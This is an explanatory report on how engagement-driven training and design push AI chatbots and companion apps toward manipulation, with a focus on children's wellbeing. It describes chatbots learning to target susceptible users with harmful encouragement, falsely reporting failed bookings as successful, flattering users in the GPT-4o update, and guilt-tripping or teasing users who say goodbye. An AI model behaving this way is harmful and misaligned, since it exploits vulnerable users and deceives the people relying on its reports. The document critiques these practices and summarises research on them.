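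Some of the gains had little to do with emotional attachment. V10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which helped raise breadth. The team also reduced endless repetition and fixed characters that answered Hindi speakers in English. But it did not measure how much of the extra use came from better replies and how much from replies that made leaving harder.

Training a chatbot too hard on a reward model can lower engagement, as it did with V12. On users' conversations, the reward model scored V12's replies above the previous version's 71% of the time, the highest share for any version, yet people chatted slightly less. Training had raised V12's scores in ways that didn't carry over to users. The team then limited this share to 65% for later versions, although V14 reached 68% and had the largest gain in breadth. The limit protects engagement from a faulty reward model, but it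 would not stop a version that raised engagement by making people dependent.

Meta handled safety separately. Automatic classifiers checked characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and blocked any that broke the rules. Human reviewers looked at uncertain or reported characters, and each new model had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Meta also removed identifying details from conversations before using them for training. The paper gives figures for how often the models refused harmless requests, but not for how often they gave unsafe replies, nor for users' wellbeing or dependence.

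Nie and colleagues also don't say whether minors were among the users tested. They refer only to "eligible users" and give no ages. Even a test limited to registered adults would probably have included some children. The users' ages matter because the training data included romantic role-play. When the team picked practice conversations for their low scores, role-play and romantic chats turned up four times too often, and the team switched to another method.

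### Manipulation that nobody asked for

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and some rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The chatbot had started with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds of training on this feedback it was encouraging those users' urges.

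The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible in this way, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give the rest sensible advice, because this pleased both groups. Giving everyone sensible advice would please only 98% of users, and encouraging everyone would please only 2%. The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the chatbot also learned to target them without these hints.

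This behaviour is hard to detect because the average over all users hardly changes when the chatbot mistreats 2% of them. The harmful models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The attempted remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings, but it backfired in one where the chatbot had to book tickets. Training without the filter had taught the chatbot to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped this, but the chatbot tried to talk users out of booking instead.

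The experiment used simulated users, conversations of one or two turns, and models that were small by current standards. It shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real apps. None of the simulated users were children, but a lonely child who rewards a companion for agreeing that her friends are against her could easily belong to the susceptible minority.

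Meta's reliance on annotators offers some protection. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't learn to exploit that person's weaknesses. It may still learn tricks that work on most people. Meta also favoured training examples that users were likely to answer, so users' own reactions still influenced the training to some degree.

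Companion chats may be especially prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, and people bring a lot of emotion to companions. Users who feel understood are also more likely to keep talking and to confide more. The finding doesn't show that anyone trained models to be more sycophantic in emotional conversations.

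### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

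Engagement also influenced which version of ChatGPT OpenAI released. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Four of them said that in A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and the company released HH because users had responded well.

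The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, but that was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman said had been too sycophantic. The company added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a less validating model, GPT-5, followed in August. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

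At xAI, the company behind Grok, Elon Musk pressed staff to use an even more direct measure. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that he championed "user active seconds", a count of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. X already used a similar measure. Robison (2024) reported for *Fortune* that Musk had boasted of 360.7 billion user seconds a day, or about 100 million hours. According to The Independent, the account of xAI relies on leaked documents and anonymous sources, including former employees, and it doesn't establish that xAI used the number as a reward in training. But if managers judge each version of the chatbot by time spent, they can push it toward longer conversations, as such a reward would.

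Newer research suggests that users rewarding flattery, the usual explanation for why models flatter, is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose training is fully public. It found that most of the sycophancy came from the initial training on large amounts of text and later training on example replies, before any training on people's preferences. If this also holds for commercial chatbots, removing thumbs-up data won't be enough to prevent flattery, because the company's choice of examples may already have taught it to the model. User feedback may still have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, since a model that starts out sycophantic can become more so when a company adds a reward for approval.

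All of these cases could happen without a company wanting to manipulate users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that it matters more whether the company could have foreseen the manipulation and acted to prevent it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other companies have also had a public example since the GPT-4o update, which Meta's researchers cite when they explain the problem with thumbs-ups.

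### When engagement means usefulness

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's interest in whether people return, saying this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". There is a good deal of truth in that, because people tend to abandon products that don't work. Some of the changes that raised engagement at Meta were plainly good for users. The share of test replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 27% to 6% between V2 and V8, and the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a hard set of test cases. A girl who practises Spanish with a character might use it more after such fixes, and her parents would probably be pleased.

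But suppose a boy opens the same app six nights a week because he can't sleep without talking to his companion. If the girl is also active six days a week, they count equally towards breadth. For some tasks, a better chatbot may reduce engagement, since a clear answer to a chemistry question can end the conversation, while a vague one leads to two more messages.

Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness than time spent. In Chai's test, rewarding replies that users didn't ask to replace barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by a quarter, which fits OpenAI's argument. The GPT-4o update is evidence against that argument, because users returned more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged unsafe to keep.

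### Measures that could tell them apart

Later regret is one possible measure. A week after a chat, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they wish they had spent less time on it, then compare the answers between the two groups in an A/B test. The girl practising Spanish would probably say no, and the boy might say yes. However, children don't always recognise that a habit is bad for them.

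*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In about 0.018% of them, users appeared to have acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Some had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 like these. The true share is probably higher, because many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

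Measuring harm by users' regret can also miss the people who are worst affected. In another 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as the belief that there was an elaborate conspiracy against them. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they saw no reason to regret the conversations.

Wellbeing surveys can catch some of this because they don't depend on users blaming the chatbot. A company could ask both groups in an A/B test about sleep, mood and time with friends, before the test and again some weeks later. In research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since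 unhappy people may use the chatbot more.

Companies could also ask users what they want from a conversation and check later whether the users got it. This works well for homework or advice on making friends. It is harder with a companion, because many users want only company or entertainment. Still, a teenager could set a goal such as "help me get to bed by eleven", and the app could count how many nights she met it.

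A large company should have enough users to run such tests. To detect a rise in regret from 10% to 11% of users, it would need answers from about 15,000 people in each group, and Meta's characters have millions of users. Time is a bigger obstacle, because dependence may take months to develop and Meta's tests lasted a week. Users who are struggling may also be less likely to answer a survey.

*Position* (2026) goes further and argues for training models to serve people's long-term wellbeing instead of their short-term approval. This is a better aim, but if surveys measure wellbeing, a chatbot rewarded for good answers could learn to influence them, just as one rewarded for thumbs-ups can learn to flatter. It therefore seems safer to keep at least one wellbeing measure out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a new version. The OpenAI and Claude studies measured how people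 fared with chatbots already in use, and neither set such a release rule. OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour comes closer, but it applies to behaviour in tests, so it could miss harm that appears only after months of use.

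## How companions keep a user from leaving

Training can make a chatbot clingy, but designers have to build features such as streak counters, push notifications and paywalls. Some of these features bring people back after they have left, and others make it harder to leave.

### Memory and messages that come first

Many companions store details from earlier chats and mention them later. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots. One of them, a 23-year-old user of the companion app BIMOBIMO, said that her companion would suddenly bring up some small thing she had told it long before, which made her feel that it had really remembered.

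Memory saves users from having to explain things like their family twice, but it also makes a companion harder to replace. Even if a rival app has a better model, its companion has no information about the user at the start.

A chatbot can also use stored details when it messages a user first. In 2025 Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train chatbots to send unprompted messages. The project, known internally as Project Omni, involved chatbots that people create in Meta's AI Studio, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. In a sample message reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers ideas for the next film night. Meta confirmed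 the test. Stuff reports that, under the guidelines, the project should be of value to users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

According to The Decoder, Meta let a chatbot write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and then allowed just one follow-up. This rules out the worst pestering, but five messages take only a few minutes, so a character can still write to almost anyone who has given it a proper try. Someone who has tried ten characters could presumably hear from all ten, unless Meta also limits the total.

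Unprompted messages can produce extra visits, which are valuable to a social app. Not all of these messages are cheerful. When a 21-year-old Character.AI user travelled to see her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else, including one that read, "I could be better."

### Levels, streaks and clothes

In July 2025 xAI added two romantic companions to the Grok app: Ani, an anime-style woman of 22, and Valentine, a man of about 27. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger describes how users progress through levels of conversation that unlock more sexual content, such as lingerie for Ani. According to online guides, users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams.

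Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts for ages 13 to 17. The testers found that their relationship level rose when they spent time talking or did things the companion "likes", and that keeping up a streak unlocked clothing. A streak usually counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day, so a user with a longer streak loses more by skipping a day. The app also sent push notifications inviting users to continue scenes, including sexual ones.

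Teenagers who gave their real age in the app could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, though, it began to reply in the adult companions' voices and with explicit sexual content. Teenagers who gave a false date of birth got the adult companions immediately, and the website didn't ask for an age. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the iPhone app was reportedly rated 12 and over when the companions launched. By January 2026, it was rated 13 and over.

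### Need and jealousy

A companion that seems to need its user gives them a reason to stay even when they no longer enjoy the chat. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults grew attached to these toys even though they knew the toys weren't alive.

A chatbot can ask for care in words. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it would repeatedly ask whether she really did. When another participant, who used ChatGPT as a companion, mentioned that he was tired of studying, the reply included a worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what had caused the concern, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's stated feelings. Julian De Freitas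 of Harvard Business School, who studies how people respond to AI, calls companions "hyper attachment and caregiving targets" in the title of a May 2026 working paper that the HBS AI Institute summarises.

Jealousy can have a similar effect. A Grok user named Carlos told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. He told Conger that the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. Carlos later deleted his chat history, which effectively erased its memory of him.

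The jealousy of Ani, one of Grok's personas, fairly clearly comes from its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot before a conversation. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed these prompts. A copy of Ani's, published on a personal blog as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, tells the model that it is in a codependent relationship with the user, is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and should shout expletives when jealous. The copy is probably genuine, because MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes several of the same phrases from xAI's instructions.

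The prompt for another Grok persona, a conspiracy theorist, includes the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." Common Sense Media's testers noticed that Grok's public account on X also ended its replies with questions. If every reply ends with a question, the user is always the one who has to break off the conversation.

### Paywalls in the middle of an argument

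The BIMOBIMO user also described arguments in which her companion angrily blocked her and she had to win it back. The app limited her free messages each day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more.

An argument takes many short messages, so an ordinary daily limit can interrupt one even if nobody planned it. We can't tell from one user's report whether the company wanted its chatbot to start arguments, but it earned money from them either way.

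A 20-year-old man who used the apps Kindroid and Xoul thought the $40 he paid was worth it because the companion helped his mental health. He had tried to leave Kindroid but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. xAI gives only paying subscribers full access to Grok's companions, so a user who grows attached during free use has a reason to subscribe.

### What happens after a goodbye

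The best evidence on these tactics concerns goodbyes, when users say explicitly that they want to leave. De Freitas and his colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users on three apps said goodbye to their companion, more often after long conversations.

The team then audited six apps, holding 200 conversations on each. After four exchanges with the chatbot, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the reply.

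| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, an app for mental health and wellbeing. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with American adults. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply, either neutral or one of the five manipulative ones, and could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in a made-up app and rated, among other things,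 how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
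| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that manipulative replies increased engagement after users said goodbye "up to 14-fold". That figure is for messages sent after the teaser, and it is so large mainly because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the teaser led to about three more messages and 80 more seconds in the chat.

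At the invented prices used earlier for a chatbot with ads, those seconds would bring in about 0.27 cents and the extra messages would cost about 0.17 cents. The company would make a tenth of a cent per goodbye, or $10,000 a day on ten million goodbyes. The extra time alone is a fairly weak reason to write such replies on purpose. The company would have a stronger reason if the replies brought people back the next day, but the experiments didn't measure this.

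People stayed because the teaser made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, and angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, those who got the teaser after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Their enjoyment ratings were nearly the same, at 57 and 58. The teaser worked just as well after a five-minute chat.

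The team also read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. Some protested ("Are you threatening me?"), but 43% answered politely, and one person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A reward model that counts any further message as success would score all of the chatbot's manipulative replies in these conversations as successes.

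Some of the tactics could drive users away. Restraint and neediness raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points and made them more likely to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to answer had a smaller effect on quitting and warning others, and none on whether people thought the company deserved to be sued. The teaser kept people longest but did not measurably increase any of these risks to the company. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" this way. A summary of the study in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving if they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

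These ratings were of an imaginary app, and real users may complain about a companion for months without cancelling. But if the ratings do predict how real users behave, a subscription company has a commercial reason to drop pleading and restraint, but not teasers.

### When users try to break up

The people in the experiments had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, while Chen and Hiniker's participants had been with their companions for between a month and two years. They came from seven countries and were between 18 and 25 during the relationship. The researchers found them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social app RedNote, and interviewed each for about an hour. Thirteen also shared screenshots, such as one of a bedtime conversation, and one of them shared a whole chat history. The researchers could use these to check part of what people remembered against what the chatbot had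 written.

Chen and Hiniker call the tactics they found "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. In some patterns, companions create intimacy by escalating the relationship, agreeing with whatever the user feels and insisting that they are real. In others, they encourage dependence by asking for care, promising to always be available and asking endless follow-up questions. In the last group, they violate the user's boundaries by being possessive, sending unwanted sexual messages and provoking arguments.

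Conversations with a companion could turn romantic quickly. One woman's chatbot ended an essay with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she was willing, and their romance began. Another companion took its user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed.

The worst case involved the 21-year-old woman who had received the playground proposal. Another user had created her Character.AI companion, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her and put her off another AI relationship.

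One Replika user found it easier to leave but still hesitated. She had decided to delete the app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in years later to look up her chats for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

A sample of sixteen volunteers can show that such messages occur, but not how common they are. Some had posted publicly about their relationships with companions, so they may be more involved than most users. The volunteers also chose which screenshots to share. The evidence about payment is weaker still, because only one person reported a link between arguments and paywalls.

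### Designed, learned or copied

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". This is clearly true of streaks and levels, which developers have to build deliberately. It is less certain that a chatbot's replies are designed to do this. A clingy reply may come from an instruction, as Ani's jealousy did, from training that rewards engagement, or from the novels and conversations from which the model learned how people talk.

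Human dialogue could explain much of this manipulation. The most common tactic in the audit was "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Jealous lovers are also common in fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so part of the manipulation may come from the personalities that users like to write and talk to. The companies still decide which characters to promote and whether a character may ignore a goodbye.

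Chai doesn't fit well with the idea that engagement training is the main cause of manipulative farewells. The company published its method of training for longer conversations in 2023, yet its app had the lowest rate of these farewells among the five apps that used them. This is only one comparison, and Chai may have changed its models since publishing the method. The researchers also accessed Chai through a developer interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

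Five of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. OpenAI probably did not instruct ChatGPT to express worry that a tired student would abandon it. The model could have learned this behavior in training or been playing a role the student had set up.

A company could test whether engagement training caused this behavior by sending the same goodbyes to the same character before and after the training. Outsiders usually can't, because they have no access to the earlier model. The cause makes little difference to a 14-year-old who is still awake at midnight, but it affects the remedy. xAI could quickly delete the line about jealousy from Ani's prompt. Behavior learned in training may persist until the company retrains the model or checks its replies to goodbyes before users see them.

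### Adults and children

Everyone in both studies was an adult, and the average age in the farewell experiments was between 42 and 46. De Freitas and his colleagues list the effect on adolescents as a question for future research.

The effect may well be stronger on children. Guilt didn't explain why adults stayed, probably because they had known the companion for only 15 minutes. A child who has talked to the same character every night for months might feel guilty about leaving. Many adults were also polite to a machine they had just met, and children may feel more pressure to be polite because their parents teach them not to walk away while someone is speaking. A 12-year-old may also be slower than an adult to recognise a teaser as a trick.

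Teenagers may often close an app without saying goodbye, which leaves the chatbot no farewell to answer. Some would laugh at a chatbot that role-plays grabbing their arm. Common Sense Media's tests show what Grok sends to teenagers' accounts, but not how teenagers respond.

An experiment that deliberately manipulates children would be hard to justify, but a company could learn much of the same from its existing records by comparing how long teenagers stay after different replies from its chatbot.

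### Apps that let people go

Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. If even 1.5% of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be below 5%. A chatbot that people use for emotional support can therefore let them leave without manipulation almost every time.

Flourish, however, is a different kind of product from an app that offers fictional boyfriends, and people who want drama may not find it there. Comparing the other apps with each other is therefore more useful. Talkie and Character.AI both offer a large choice of characters, but Talkie's replies were manipulative more than twice as often. If PolyBuzz matched Chai's rate, it would send over three-quarters fewer manipulative farewells.

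Nobody has compared the apps' retention or revenue with and without these tactics, so companies might lose users or money by letting people go. They would probably lose little by dropping pleading and restraint, which gained the least time or annoyed people the most. They could lose more by dropping teasers.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship, match the user's level of intimacy and stop ending every reply with a question. Accepting a goodbye is the easiest of these to check. Before releasing a new version, a company could repeat De Freitas's audit with 200 goodbyes and two people to read the replies.

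## What is known about the effects on children

A teaser that keeps someone in a chat for another 80 seconds does no obvious harm by itself. Parents and regulators worry more about what may follow, such as a child who gradually stops seeing friends or gets dangerous advice when very distressed.

The evidence on these effects comes from several kinds of research. Testers who pose as teenagers can find out what a chatbot can say, but not how often real children hear it. A survey can show that companion users are lonelier than other children without explaining why. A study that follows the same people for a year can show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first. Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a chatbot caused a change, but researchers have run them mostly on adults. Individual cases show in detail what happened to one child, though not what would have happened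 without the chatbot.

### Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

*AI Companions Decoded* (Common Sense Media, 2025) describes the best-known tests. Common Sense Media worked with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, to assess Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, sex and mental health crises, according to *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025).

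The testers easily got past the apps' age limits and Character.AI's extra protections for teenagers. Companions took part in sexual role-play and said they were real and had feelings. When one tester showed signs of serious mental illness and suggested doing something dangerous, the companion encouraged the idea. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when testers mentioned their friends were worried about how much they used a companion, the companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. The organisation rated this type of product "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18.

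A second round of tests, published in August 2025, covered Meta AI and Meta's AI characters, which children can reach from Instagram. Only about one in five conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide led to appropriate crisis help. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described a month of extreme dieting and exercise, Meta AI agreed with a false belief about hunger and recommended weight-loss influencers. Torney told a US Senate subcommittee that The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently confirmed many of the results. His colleagues were still getting harmful replies on 12 September, four days before the hearing.

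These tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed in 2025. They don't show how many children were affected, because the testers chose subjects where failure would be serious and often kept going after a first refusal. Common Sense Media also campaigns for a ban on companions for minors, so it has some interest in alarming results, although the transcripts are alarming in themselves.

The transcripts don't establish Torney's claim that putting engagement first in the design caused the failures. A chatbot that agrees with whatever users say might give the same reply about dieting, even if its maker had never measured engagement. Torney's argument about long conversations is more convincing. He says that as a chat grows, the accumulated messages crowd out the model's safety instructions and its safeguards get weaker. If he is right, a company that makes chats longer also exposes more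 children to the chatbot when it is least reliable.

### Why lonely teenagers and companions go together

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest survey to link AI friendship with loneliness, covering people aged 15 to 22. Gault reports that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

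A survey can find a link between companion use and loneliness even if the companion has no effect on anyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and 40% of the lonely teenagers use a companion, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 240 users, 80 (33%) would be lonely, compared with 120 of the 760 non-users (16%). Users would be about twice as likely to be lonely, only because lonely teenagers were more likely to use the companion.

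A companion that does cause loneliness could produce the same figures. A boy with plenty of friends might start a long story with a character in October, stay home on several Friday nights to continue it, and find by spring that his friends have stopped inviting him. Both explanations can also be true of the same child. A girl might turn to a companion because she is lonely after changing schools, and then make less effort to meet her new classmates.

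Circumstances at home may also explain part of the link, because a child without safety at home, money or supportive relationships may be both lonely and fond of a chatbot. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study in which wellbeing was more strongly associated with these circumstances than with online habits. In the Gallup study, young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, country and the quality of the relationship with parents.

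What young people use AI for also seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on adolescents, describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety. Those who used it for learning and exploration had less of both and were less lonely. This could be because unhappy people seek comfort from chatbots, or because chatbots have a harmful effect only in emotional conversations.

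Most teenagers who use companions still spend time with their friends, but some may confide in them less. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that 80% of companion users in Common Sense's spring 2025 survey spent more time with real friends than with companions, and a third had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

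### Studies that follow people over time

Surveying the same people twice can help researchers tell whether lonely people turn to AI companions, companions cause loneliness, or both. Loneliness at the start should predict a later rise in use if lonely people turn to companions, while use at the start should predict a later rise in loneliness if companions cause it.

Few studies have followed adolescents over time. In one from China, according to Nagata and colleagues, teenagers with more anxiety and depression later became more dependent on AI, partly because they used it to escape their feelings or find company. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. This is some of the best evidence that distress comes before dependence. However, the study looked at dependence on AI in general rather than on companions, and a companion could make a child lonelier without a measurable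 rise in depression.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more, according to a summary by Moen (2026), *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, published by a wellness app.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both times, they measured how far chatbots had become part of users' daily lives and how much users turned to them for companionship and confided in them. In the second survey, they also asked how much time users spent with others in person.

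Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. It predicted heavier use a year later, and those who were heavy users by then spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The researchers express each link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

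−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This difference is very small. If wellbeing scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be about a fifth of a point. A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people, as in the experiment where a chatbot learned to mistreat only 2% of its users. But this study gives no reason to think that companions make most users miserable.

The order of events is also unclear. Although the study lasted a year, this calculation uses only the second survey's data on chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing, so people may have used the chatbot more because they were seeing friends less. The 743 people who didn't answer the second survey may also have fared differently from those who did.

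People in the study who used chatbots more heavily at the start had about twice the odds of still using them a year later, while those who used them mainly for companionship were not clearly more or less likely to continue. A daily habit may therefore have brought in more revenue for Character.AI than a close relationship. People with the habit also tended to use chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start.

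### What randomised trials have found

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who uses the chatbot, so loneliness can't be the reason someone is in the chatbot group. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a trial in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. A University of British Columbia trial, described in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), compared a chatbot with a human stranger. Julian De Freitas's working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites a trial that compared a companion with word games.

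The largest of these trials is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a month-long study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked its 981 participants, all adults, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly gave people a text version, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Zhao and colleagues instead asked people who already used ChatGPT to stop using AI assistants.

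| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days | Daily companion chats or a control group | Loneliness fell after each chat and was clearly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days |
| Canadian students, in The Star | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow new student, a chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Loneliness fell by about 9% with the student and 2% with the chatbot or journal |
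| 183 people, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 21 days | A companion or word games | Word games were more habit-forming, according to a check four weeks later |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or expressive voice | People who chose to chat longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI or one day without it | Loneliness fell slightly, and people spent more time with others |

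The first two results are compatible because they address different questions. Talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while, but over two weeks it helped new students no more than writing a sentence in a journal, and much less than texting another new student. Whether a companion helps a child probably depends on what the child would do otherwise. An hour with a chatbot may be better than an hour alone in bed looking at posts about other people's parties, but worse than an hour with a friend.

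The result about word games casts some doubt on the claim that companions are addictive by nature. But the researchers in that study told people to chat every day. People who choose to use a companion that sends notifications and tracks streaks could form stronger habits.

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

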